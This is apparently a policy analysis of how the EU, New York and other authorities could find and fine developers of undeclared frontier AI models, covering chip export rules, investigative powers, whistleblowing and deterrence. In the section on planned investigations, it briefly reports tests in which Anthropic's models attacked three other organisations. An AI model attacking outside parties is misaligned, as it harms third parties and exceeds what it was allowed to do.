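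The representative's listed tasks include checking that the provider meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55, but not that it has notified the Commission as Article 52 requires. However, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking any of its obligations under the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, so one that discovered an undeclared model would have to report its own client. This is a weak form of detection because the client pays the representative and controls most of what it sees. After a resignation, the Commission would also have nobody in the EU to deal with.

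The open-source exemption leaves another gap. A foreign developer that estimates its open-weight model's training compute at just below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission or appoint a representative. If officials doubted the estimate, they would have to write to the company abroad, and it might not reply.

Little public evidence shows which Chinese and US developers have appointed representatives, because Article 54 does not require anyone to publish their names. The best clue is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) by Mätzler, who founded Prighter, a firm that acts as a representative for such providers. At least some providers have therefore appointed one, though Mätzler does not identify them. He reports that the AI Office's requests of 24 August 2026 show it expects providers to have appointed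 representatives by now, an expectation that benefits his firm.

The largest US developers are easier for EU regulators to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, deal with European customers through Irish subsidiaries, which have staff and contracts in the EU. A Chinese developer that only publishes model weights may have no staff or contracts there.

EU data protection law has required many foreign companies to appoint representatives since 2018, and its record suggests that some will not comply. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for not appointing a representative. Such a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe.

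### "In whole or in part in New York state"

New York's law also covers foreign developers, but a developer's connection to the state can be much weaker. The bill published by the New York State Senate covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, and sets no minimum for "in part". If an engineer worked on the Singapore company's model from an apartment in Brooklyn, that might be enough to bring the model under the law during training.

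The bill describes this connection in two slightly different ways. The general clause, section 1425, depends on where the model is operating, regardless of who runs it, while section 1428, which contains the duty to file, depends on what the developer does. If the German firm ran the downloaded model on a server in New York, the model would be operating in the state, but the firm would be operating it rather than the developer.

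The upload would then be the developer's own connection to New York. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so uploading it to a site in New York would probably count as deployment. If the site and its servers were in Texas, New York's lawyers would have to argue that it was enough that New Yorkers could download the weights. They would have an easier case against a developer that sold subscriptions to people in New York.

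Even if the duty applies, New York would have little power over the company. The disclosure statement must name three contacts, but the law doesn't require any of them to be in the state and doesn't authorize them to accept a lawsuit there. New York could sue in its own courts, but if the company had no assets in the United States, the state would need help from a court in Singapore to collect a penalty. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

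The US Constitution may also limit how far the law reaches. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) points out that few people have considered whether some state AI laws break the constitutional limits on governing conduct in other states. The Supreme Court narrowed those limits in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were outside the state. New York's filing duty is probably easier to defend than that ban, since it only requires a company to identify itself and doesn't regulate how it trains models elsewhere. The duty would be most open to challenge if a company's connection to New York were as slight as having one engineer there.

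### New York, California and Illinois

A developer with customers across the United States has to comply with three state laws on frontier models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find that New York copied much of its law, including most of the key definitions, from California's SB 53. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 as the third in what looks like a coordinated set.

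California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York adds the disclosure statement and a dedicated office, and Illinois adds independent audits. New York allows 72 hours to report most incidents, while California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A developer that meets New York's deadline will usually meet the others.

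The three state laws share their main definitions, which saves developers work but does little to catch models that one law misses. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, falls outside all three. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's main threshold covers all of these models, while the states' threshold covers only the top three. These counts are estimates from public information, so the true numbers may be higher.

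The overlap between state laws helps officials find a developer that has complied in one state but not another. A company that has published a safety framework for California or hired an auditor for Illinois has given strong evidence that it trains frontier models. If that company has some connection with New York but is missing from the state's list, the New York office has good reason to ask why.

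### Federal opposition and federal bills

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and officials to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026.

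The order does not cancel any state law. It asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override the states' rules, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think the commission probably lacks the authority and expect that only Congress could override them. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version left it out. Dunne credits the order with helping to weaken or narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it had not stopped the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

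The task force is fairly unlikely to succeed if it challenges New York's disclosure statement. Alston & Bird consider the states' safety disclosures similar to reports that companies already file about workplaces, clinical trials and chemical plants. New York's statement is even more routine, since it is a list of owners and contacts.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of the states' approach into federal law and override the states' own laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but believes that losing the state laws would make it harmful overall. Unless the Act created its own register of developers, overriding New York's law would leave the United States without one.

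By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026):

| Proposal | Main feature | Likely effect on finding undeclared models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what developers must submit |
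| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Officials would know of every model submitted for release, but perhaps not of internal ones |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators might notice an undeclared training run |

The effects in the last column are inferences from the main features. The SAFE AI draft would help enforcement most, because an on-site evaluator can compare what a company declares with what its staff are working on. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it isn't clear how the government could place evaluators in a company based in Singapore.

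### Control through chips

The US government has found it easier to follow American chips abroad than to follow foreign developers. Under guidance issued on 31 May 2026, a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced American chips, even if they go to a subsidiary in another country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, and "D:5" is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. The guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips that someone else had bought.

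A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in the listed countries or Macau, or have a parent company there. The rule applies worldwide.

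Computing is significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The chips in the earlier examples perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each scores 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

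At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach New York's. The chip rule therefore applies long before most Chinese developers could train a model that either registry covers. If the company in Singapore had a Chinese parent, its 50,000 chips would be about 67 times the limit.

The rule puts the duty on those who supply and hold the chips, so the United States does not need cooperation from the developer or from Malaysia. It also covers a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already providing this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They will want to replace their chips when they become outdated, so the threat of restrictions is serious even for a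 company with no assets in the United States.

The US now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies can be exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Those reports and licence applications could give the US government a partial record of where large numbers of chips go, which no AI registry has.

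The rule doesn't require anyone to report what they train, so an American or Indian developer could use the same Malaysian data centre for an undeclared run without breaching it. It also doesn't restrict the finished model, and it formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting certain model weights, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce.

The rule's effect depends largely on what suppliers know, and a data-centre operator may not be able to tell that a customer in Singapore belongs to a Chinese group. A developer that spread its training across unconnected operators might claim that their sites were not "linked", but the definition includes digital links, and the sites would have to exchange data. The rule does not apply to chips made in China.

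A government could combine the two approaches by making registration a condition of a chip licence, which the November rule doesn't do. The operator in Malaysia would then have to check that each large customer had declared its training runs, or risk losing its supply of chips. Such a condition would also give the United States final authority over who could train models in other countries, which their governments would probably resent.

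### Do developers move to avoid registration?

Critics of AI regulation often warn that strict rules will drive developers to places with weaker ones. A developer might relocate, withhold its product from the market or ignore the law, and each response affects a registry differently.

Relocating would do little to help a developer avoid the EU's rule or New York's, because both cover developers that serve those markets from abroad. A company that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept its French customers would still have to notify the Commission. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with EU data protection law, because running separate systems for each market costs more.

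There appears to be no documented case of a developer moving its headquarters to avoid registering a model. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Filing a short notice costs far less than moving a company, so a registry alone is unlikely to drive developers away. Heavier duties attached to registration, such as audits, might give some developers a stronger reason to move.

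Chinese developers have avoided hardware restrictions by using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import, a practice the November rule addresses. The benefit is large enough to justify moving a training run abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

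The chip rule may also encourage companies to move their headquarters, since it depends on where a company and its parent are based. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, before the rule existed. A company that moved this way and had no Chinese parent would fall outside the rule as Morrison Foerster describe it.

Developers have more often withheld products. Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under terms that gave people and companies based in the EU no licence to the versions that could process images. Europeans could still use finished products containing those models. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its dispute with regulators at the time was mostly about using personal data for training, so registration was not the cause.

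Governments can also order a developer to withhold a model. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such an order can make a foreign registry less complete even if no one breaks the registry's rules. For example, if a developer never offers a model in the EU, the Commission may have no entry for it, even though someone could still use the model in a cyber-attack that affects Europe.

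A developer with no presence in a country risks the least by ignoring its laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. According to the authority, the companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, although Italians could use the service. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The case was about privacy, but a foreign developer could give the European Commission the same answer about an undeclared model.

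Developers therefore seem unlikely to relocate to avoid a registry, despite the usual warning. A regulator is more likely to face a developer that stays where it is and doesn't reply, or one that keeps its most capable model off the local market and so has nothing to declare there.

### Sharing reports and recognising registrations

Regulators could compare what a developer has told each of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform is a practical choice because New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

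New York's bill gives the office wide discretion to share incident reports and summaries of risks from internal models with "other governmental entities", which are not limited to American ones. California's law is narrower. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it lets state officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". If that last phrase means only California's agencies, New York could send reports to California, but California could not send its own to New York.

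Confidentiality also complicates sharing reports between states. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own freedom of information law, but that exemption doesn't bind Illinois or California. California protects reports submitted under its own law, but that protection might not cover a report from New York. A developer would have reason to object to sharing unless the states first agreed on how to protect its information. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements.

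Sharing records would expose inconsistent declarations. If the Singapore company had notified the Commission of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but filed nothing in New York, officials who compared their records would notice the discrepancy. Sharing would not reveal a run that the company had declared to neither authority.

Mutual recognition would go further, because each regulator would accept a registration made with another. New York's law has a limited version of this. The office can designate a federal incident-reporting standard, and a developer that follows it meets the state's requirement if it also sends New York a copy. The provision doesn't cover the disclosure statement or other states' laws.

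One jurisdiction can accept registration in another only if their registries record roughly the same things. The EU's registry covers models, New York's covers developers and China's covers public services, so an entry in one could not replace an entry in another. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, from state bills to voluntary commitments, and found that all of them included safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It does not list registration among the shared measures.

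Governments could start with a shared form covering the company, its owners, each model, its compute and the country where the training took place. A developer would complete it once and send it to every regulator entitled to it. This would save honest developers some work and make gaps easier to see. But if one country accepted entries without checking them, its mistakes would spread to every country that recognised its registrations.

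### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies or models. A new international organisation would check whether each country's laws and enforcement met agreed standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

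The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and banking. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, so a government has a reason to improve its controls even though the task force can't fine it.

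In the example of the Singapore company, certification would make enforcement the duty of the governments with power over the companies involved. If the standards included registration, Malaysia would have to make the data-centre operator report the rental of 50,000 chips, and Singapore would have to make the developer declare its model. A country that failed to do so could lose access to new chips. The Commission and New York would no longer have to pursue a foreign company themselves.

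The plan would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, which train most frontier models, because few governments would stop trading with either after an international body withdrew its certificate. An import ban would also become harder to define as more companies used AI, since almost any product might have some in its supply chain. A certificate would be only as reliable as the inspections behind it, and Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres. Certification could still work among smaller countries that host data centres and depend on imported chips, such as Malaysia.

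The main government proposals of late 2026 are less ambitious, and the published accounts of them do not include a registry:

| Proposal | What it covers | Registration of models or training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Not included |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year | Not specified |
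| Britain's "Manchester Compact", 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Not specified |

The Next Web described the Paris Call in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), Al Jazeera reported the UN chief's appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026), and the UK Prime Minister's Office set out the British plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Negotiators could add registration to the UN appeal or the British plan, because independent oversight and independent checks both require someone to know which models exist. The Paris Call is already signed, but only by six countries and ten companies, and not by the United States or China.

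MIRI researchers propose limits on large training runs, and those limits would depend on monitoring even small clusters of chips. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could alert one government to an undeclared model in the other country only after something had gone wrong.

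## Investigations, insiders and penalties

A power reading or a name missing from a public list can give officials reason to suspect an unregistered model. Before fining anyone, they have to show that a particular developer trained a model the law covers and didn't declare it. The European Commission has detailed powers for this and began using them in August 2026. New York has a simpler duty to enforce, much smaller fines and an office that gained its first full-time employee in September.

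### The Commission's powers

Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act govern how the European Commission investigates and punishes providers of general-purpose models. The Commission publishes these articles online.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Limit in a registration case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | It can ask only the model's provider |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | To check compliance, it must first find that the information it has gathered is insufficient |
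| Article 93 | Request corrective measures | The power to require compliance names Articles 53 and 54, not the duty to notify in Article 52 |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The request for information is probably the most useful of these powers against an undeclared model. The Commission can ask for anything it needs to assess a provider's compliance, which could include a list of all the models the provider has trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that had kept quiet would then have to reveal the model or give a false answer. The Commission can fine a provider for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", even if it never proves that the provider failed to declare the model. Refusing to answer is also an offence, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

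Article 91 does not let the Commission demand records from a cloud company, electricity supplier or data-centre operator unless that company is also the model's provider. The power therefore works best against a known developer that has not reported one of its models. If officials find a suspicious data centre but don't know whose model it trained, they have nobody to send a request to.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials evaluating a model to request its source code, its weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

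Officials who had the weights could run the ancestry tests described earlier, but they would still have to request training records from the developer to calculate the training compute. The forms of access listed in the regulation include the computers that host the model but not those that trained it. None of the four articles lets officials search a company's offices without warning, as the Commission can in competition cases. Most of the evidence in a registration case would therefore come from the company under suspicion.

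Article 93 doesn't cover Article 52, so the Commission can't use it to order a provider to notify. The Commission doesn't need such an order, though, because it can classify an undeclared model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. It can also fine the provider, since Article 101 covers any infringement of the Act's "relevant provisions".

### From a suspicion to a fine

A typical case would go through five stages:

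1. The Commission requests information, perhaps after a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it consults the board of national representatives and evaluates the model.
3. It opens formal proceedings.
4. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can see the documents behind the findings.
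5. It closes the case or imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years from an offence to impose a fine. If the offence continues, the five years begin only when it stops. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. A failure to notify probably counts as a continuing offence. If so, a developer that should have notified in September 2026 but did so in March 2030 could face a fine until at least March 2035, so it would gain little by waiting for the time limit to expire.

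Proving intention or negligence would be easy if a developer had trained a model with five times the threshold compute and told nobody. It would be much harder if the developer had made a low estimate within the guidelines' 30% margin. In that case, the best evidence might be an internal document showing that staff had first calculated a figure above the threshold.

### The first requests for information

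In the year before it could impose penalties, the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical discussions with them about compliance, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

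The office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations.

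Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office presumably relied in part on the notices it had received to identify these providers, so a developer that had never notified the office might have received only the standard questions, or no request at all. It is unclear whether the office asked companies about models they had not declared.

The requests may still help with later registration cases. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company that received a request in August would find it hard to argue a year later that it had never considered the question.

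### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first formal investigations are likely to concern safety rather than registration. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, as summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations would concern the Hugging Face incident described earlier and tests in which Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies further questions, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. It told Bloomberg that it had only requested information so far and was still assessing the replies.

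The possible offence is a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The dispute over whether developers must notify the Commission of models they use only internally is largely the same. If the Commission decides that the Act covered these tests, developers will find it harder to claim that they need not notify it of an unreleased model. If a court later rejects that view, many internal models could lawfully stay out of the Commission's records.

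Both cases began with disclosures by the companies. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, so the complaint may be about timing. The Commission has not yet shown that it can discover something a developer has tried to hide.

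### New York's two enforcers

New York divides enforcement between the state's Attorney General and the office that runs the registry, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI unit on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring at the time.

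A small staff may be enough to check the registry itself. Few companies have both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenues above $500 million, so one official could compare the public list with news reports, company accounts and California's published safety frameworks in a few days. If a company seemed to be missing, DIGIT could write to it, hold a hearing and impose a daily fine.

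The case would be harder if a company disputed the facts, because DIGIT might need to establish how much compute the company had used, and neither of the law's two penalty sections expressly allows the office to demand training records or inspect a data centre. The Attorney General has a broader power under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law to issue subpoenas when a business appears to be engaged in repeated or persistent illegality. Developing or operating a frontier model for months without filing could meet that description, although no court has considered it.

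### What insiders can reveal

Instruments can show that thousands of chips were busy for a month, but only an insider is likely to know why. An engineer may know whether a run continued the training of an earlier model, whether hundreds of colleagues already use the resulting model in their daily work, and whether managers split the work among several cloud companies to avoid a threshold. These facts often determine whether registration is required. An insider can also identify the company responsible and may have documents showing that an omission was deliberate.

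Training a frontier model takes many people, which makes it hard to keep secret. If each person who knows about an undeclared run has an independent chance q of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 2%, the chance of a run coming to light this way is 18% when ten people know about it, 64% when 50 do and 98% when 200 do. If better protection doubled q to 4%, the chance for 50 people would rise to 87%. People don't decide independently, however, and colleagues who all fear dismissal or own shares in the company may all stay silent. The formula still helps to explain why Robi Rahman rated rewards and protection for insiders as highly effective against private companies but not against states, which can punish a leak far more severely.

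Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer may know the size of a run without knowing whether the company's lawyers have notified the Commission, because the notices are confidential. New York employees will be able to check whether their employer has filed, because the state will publish the names of developers that have.

### Where to report an undeclared model

The EU offers three channels for reporting possible violations, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) and *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Only the first clearly covers a missing notification:

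| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Does it cover a missing notification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes, as a violation of the Act |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on the model | No | Not directly, because it covers Articles 53 to 55 |
| Complaint tool | Anyone | No | No, because it covers AI systems rather than models |

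A rival or researcher who noticed an undeclared model would therefore have no dedicated channel for reporting it, though they could still write to the AI Office. A customer could complain indirectly, because a provider that has not notified may also have skipped the risk assessments that Article 55 requires, and the downstream complaint channel covers those.

People can submit documents to the whistleblower tool in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The AI Office should tell them what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anonymity may offer little protection if only a dozen people knew about an unreported training run.

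### What protects the people who report

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive bans retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered the AI Act. Koivula and Koch, who work for organisations that campaign on AI safety and whistleblowing, explain that it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Including suppliers could matter for registration, because a technician at a cloud company may be the only person outside the developer who knows about a large training run. The technician could probably use the tool because the cloud company does business with the developer.

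Most people who train frontier models work in the United States or China, where the directive may not help them. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but European law might not stop their employer from dismissing them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative advises American insiders to consult a lawyer first, and says they may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. That protection generally depends on reporting a possible breach of securities law, such as misleading investors, and failing to file an AI registration might not count.

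The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, it would cover reports of violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public and weak security that could let others acquire AI technology. A missing New York filing breaks state law and may pose no immediate danger, so the bill might not protect someone who reports it. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is more useful here because it protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law. The state's Attorney General also has a portal for technology workers to report dangerous or illegal AI development.

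Confidentiality agreements may discourage people even where the law protects them. Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024, concerned that its agreements could hinder whistleblowers. In *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), Ganz and Koch write that a good law includes clear reporting channels, remedies for retaliation and a duty to tell employees about their rights. That duty would burden employers very little, and it would help because workers can't rely on protections they don't know about.

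### How large the fines are

A developer that fails to file in New York faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.073% of the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the law. The penalty doesn't increase with company size, so for a developer with revenues of $20 billion it would be less than 0.002% of revenue.

The Attorney General can seek much larger penalties under section 1427, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). The section applies when a large developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the law requires. It isn't clear whether a missing disclosure statement qualifies.

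There are good arguments for and against applying section 1427 to a company that fails to file its statement. In ordinary language, a statement filed with an office is a document transmitted to it, and section 1427 covers documents required anywhere in the same article. Section 1428 also imposes its daily fine "in addition to any other penalty" under that article, and the only other penalties are the Attorney General's. A company could reply that section 1428 uses the word "filed" and sets its own, much smaller penalty for this failure, and courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one. On this view, the phrase "any other penalty" would still have some purpose, because section 1428 also punishes false information, which the Attorney General may be able to pursue separately.

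The state's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the legislature expressly allowed for more than one penalty. Even so, a single violation would add at most $1 million. The law also gives customers and rivals no right to sue.

The EU's maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with no sales. The two systems differ most for large companies:

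| Annual revenue | New York, one year without filing | New York, with a $1 million fine added | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $365,000 (0.073%) | $1.365 million (0.27%) | €15 million (about 3%) |
| $20 billion | $365,000 (0.0018%) | $1.365 million (0.0068%) | $600 million (3%) |

The Commission would probably fine a provider far less than the maximum for a late notice. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and any commitments the provider has made under the EU's code of practice. New York's penalty is more predictable, but that also lets a company budget for it.

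### When a fine deters

The first section's estimate of how large a fine has to be used the simplest economic model of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company registers if:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the regulator detects the omission and imposes a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from not registering.

In New York, the main financial gain is avoiding a share of DIGIT's running costs, which large developers have to cover between them. Suppose a developer's share is $2 million a year. If the office catches it after a year, it must pay the $2 million it owed plus the daily fine, or $2.365 million in total. The condition is then:

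p × 2.365 > 2, so p > 85%

If the Attorney General could add $1 million, the developer would have to expect at least a 59% chance of being caught for registering to cost less than not filing. A well-known developer would probably register in either case, because officials would notice its absence almost immediately. A little-known one with the 20% chance of punishment used in the first section would expect to pay only $473,000 in penalties, so not filing would save it money. New York's fine is therefore large enough to deter only the companies that officials already know about.

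The larger EU fine gives a different result. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion might save €10 million by hiding a model and skipping the safety work that applies to models with systemic risk. The maximum fine would be €60 million. At a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine is €12 million, which is enough to deter the developer. If it expects the Commission to impose only a quarter of the maximum, or €15 million, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 67% to deter it.

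Better detection would help more than a higher legal maximum in this example. Suppose 50 people know about the model and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them reports it. Because the insider names the company, attribution is almost certain. If the Commission still has only a 50% chance of practical authority over the developer, the overall chance of punishment is 32%. If the fine is set at the legal maximum, its expected value rises from €12 million to €19 million without any change in the law.

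Some gains are too large for any of these fines to deter a developer from hiding a model. If hiding the model let the same developer release it three months earlier and earn an extra €200 million, the developer would still gain even if the Commission were certain to impose the full €60 million fine. A regulator would then need a non-monetary penalty, such as keeping the model off the market.

### What the formula leaves out

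A fine may be the smallest of a company's losses. Business customers and public agencies often require suppliers to confirm that they comply with the law, and an undeclared model could put a developer in breach of those contracts. If a developer with $600 million in revenue lost 1% of its sales this way, the $6 million loss would be about 16 times New York's fine for a year. Investors and insurers may also ask about compliance, and an executive who answered falsely could face a separate lawsuit.

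Officials who find one undeclared model will probably also ask what else the company has left out and whether it met its other safety duties. For a developer with other problems to hide, this scrutiny could do more harm than the fine. The prospect of it could also deter companies from reporting honest mistakes, so a regulator might offer lower penalties to those that correct an omission before anyone asks.

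Reputation is a less reliable deterrent. Few members of the public would notice a missed filing, and a developer that sells nothing under its own name has little reputation to lose. Ignoring the duty also does less damage to a company's reputation when many other companies ignore it too.

The formula also assumes that companies make a calculated choice, but many omissions probably happen because a legal team didn't know about a training run or misread a definition. A letter from the regulator would correct most of these mistakes at almost no cost. New York's daily fine also suits them, since a company that filed 30 days late would owe $30,000, which is enough to get a manager's attention but still proportionate.

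### Compliance with clinical trial reporting

The new AI registries have almost no compliance record, but older disclosure laws give some idea of what to expect. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry, within a year of completing the main data collection. The Food and Drug Administration can fine them more than $10,000 for each day they are late, ten times the daily rate New York sets for AI developers.

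*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% at any point. The rate was not improving, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone. The FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the reporting law.

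A later audit by the inspector general of the US health department found similar problems in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Of 72 trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, researchers had reported results on time for 35 and late for 12, and had not reported any for the other 25.

These figures are discouraging because the trials were already in the registry. Anyone could work out which results were overdue, whereas an AI regulator may not know that a model exists. The record suggests a large penalty has little effect if companies see that the regulator never imposes it.

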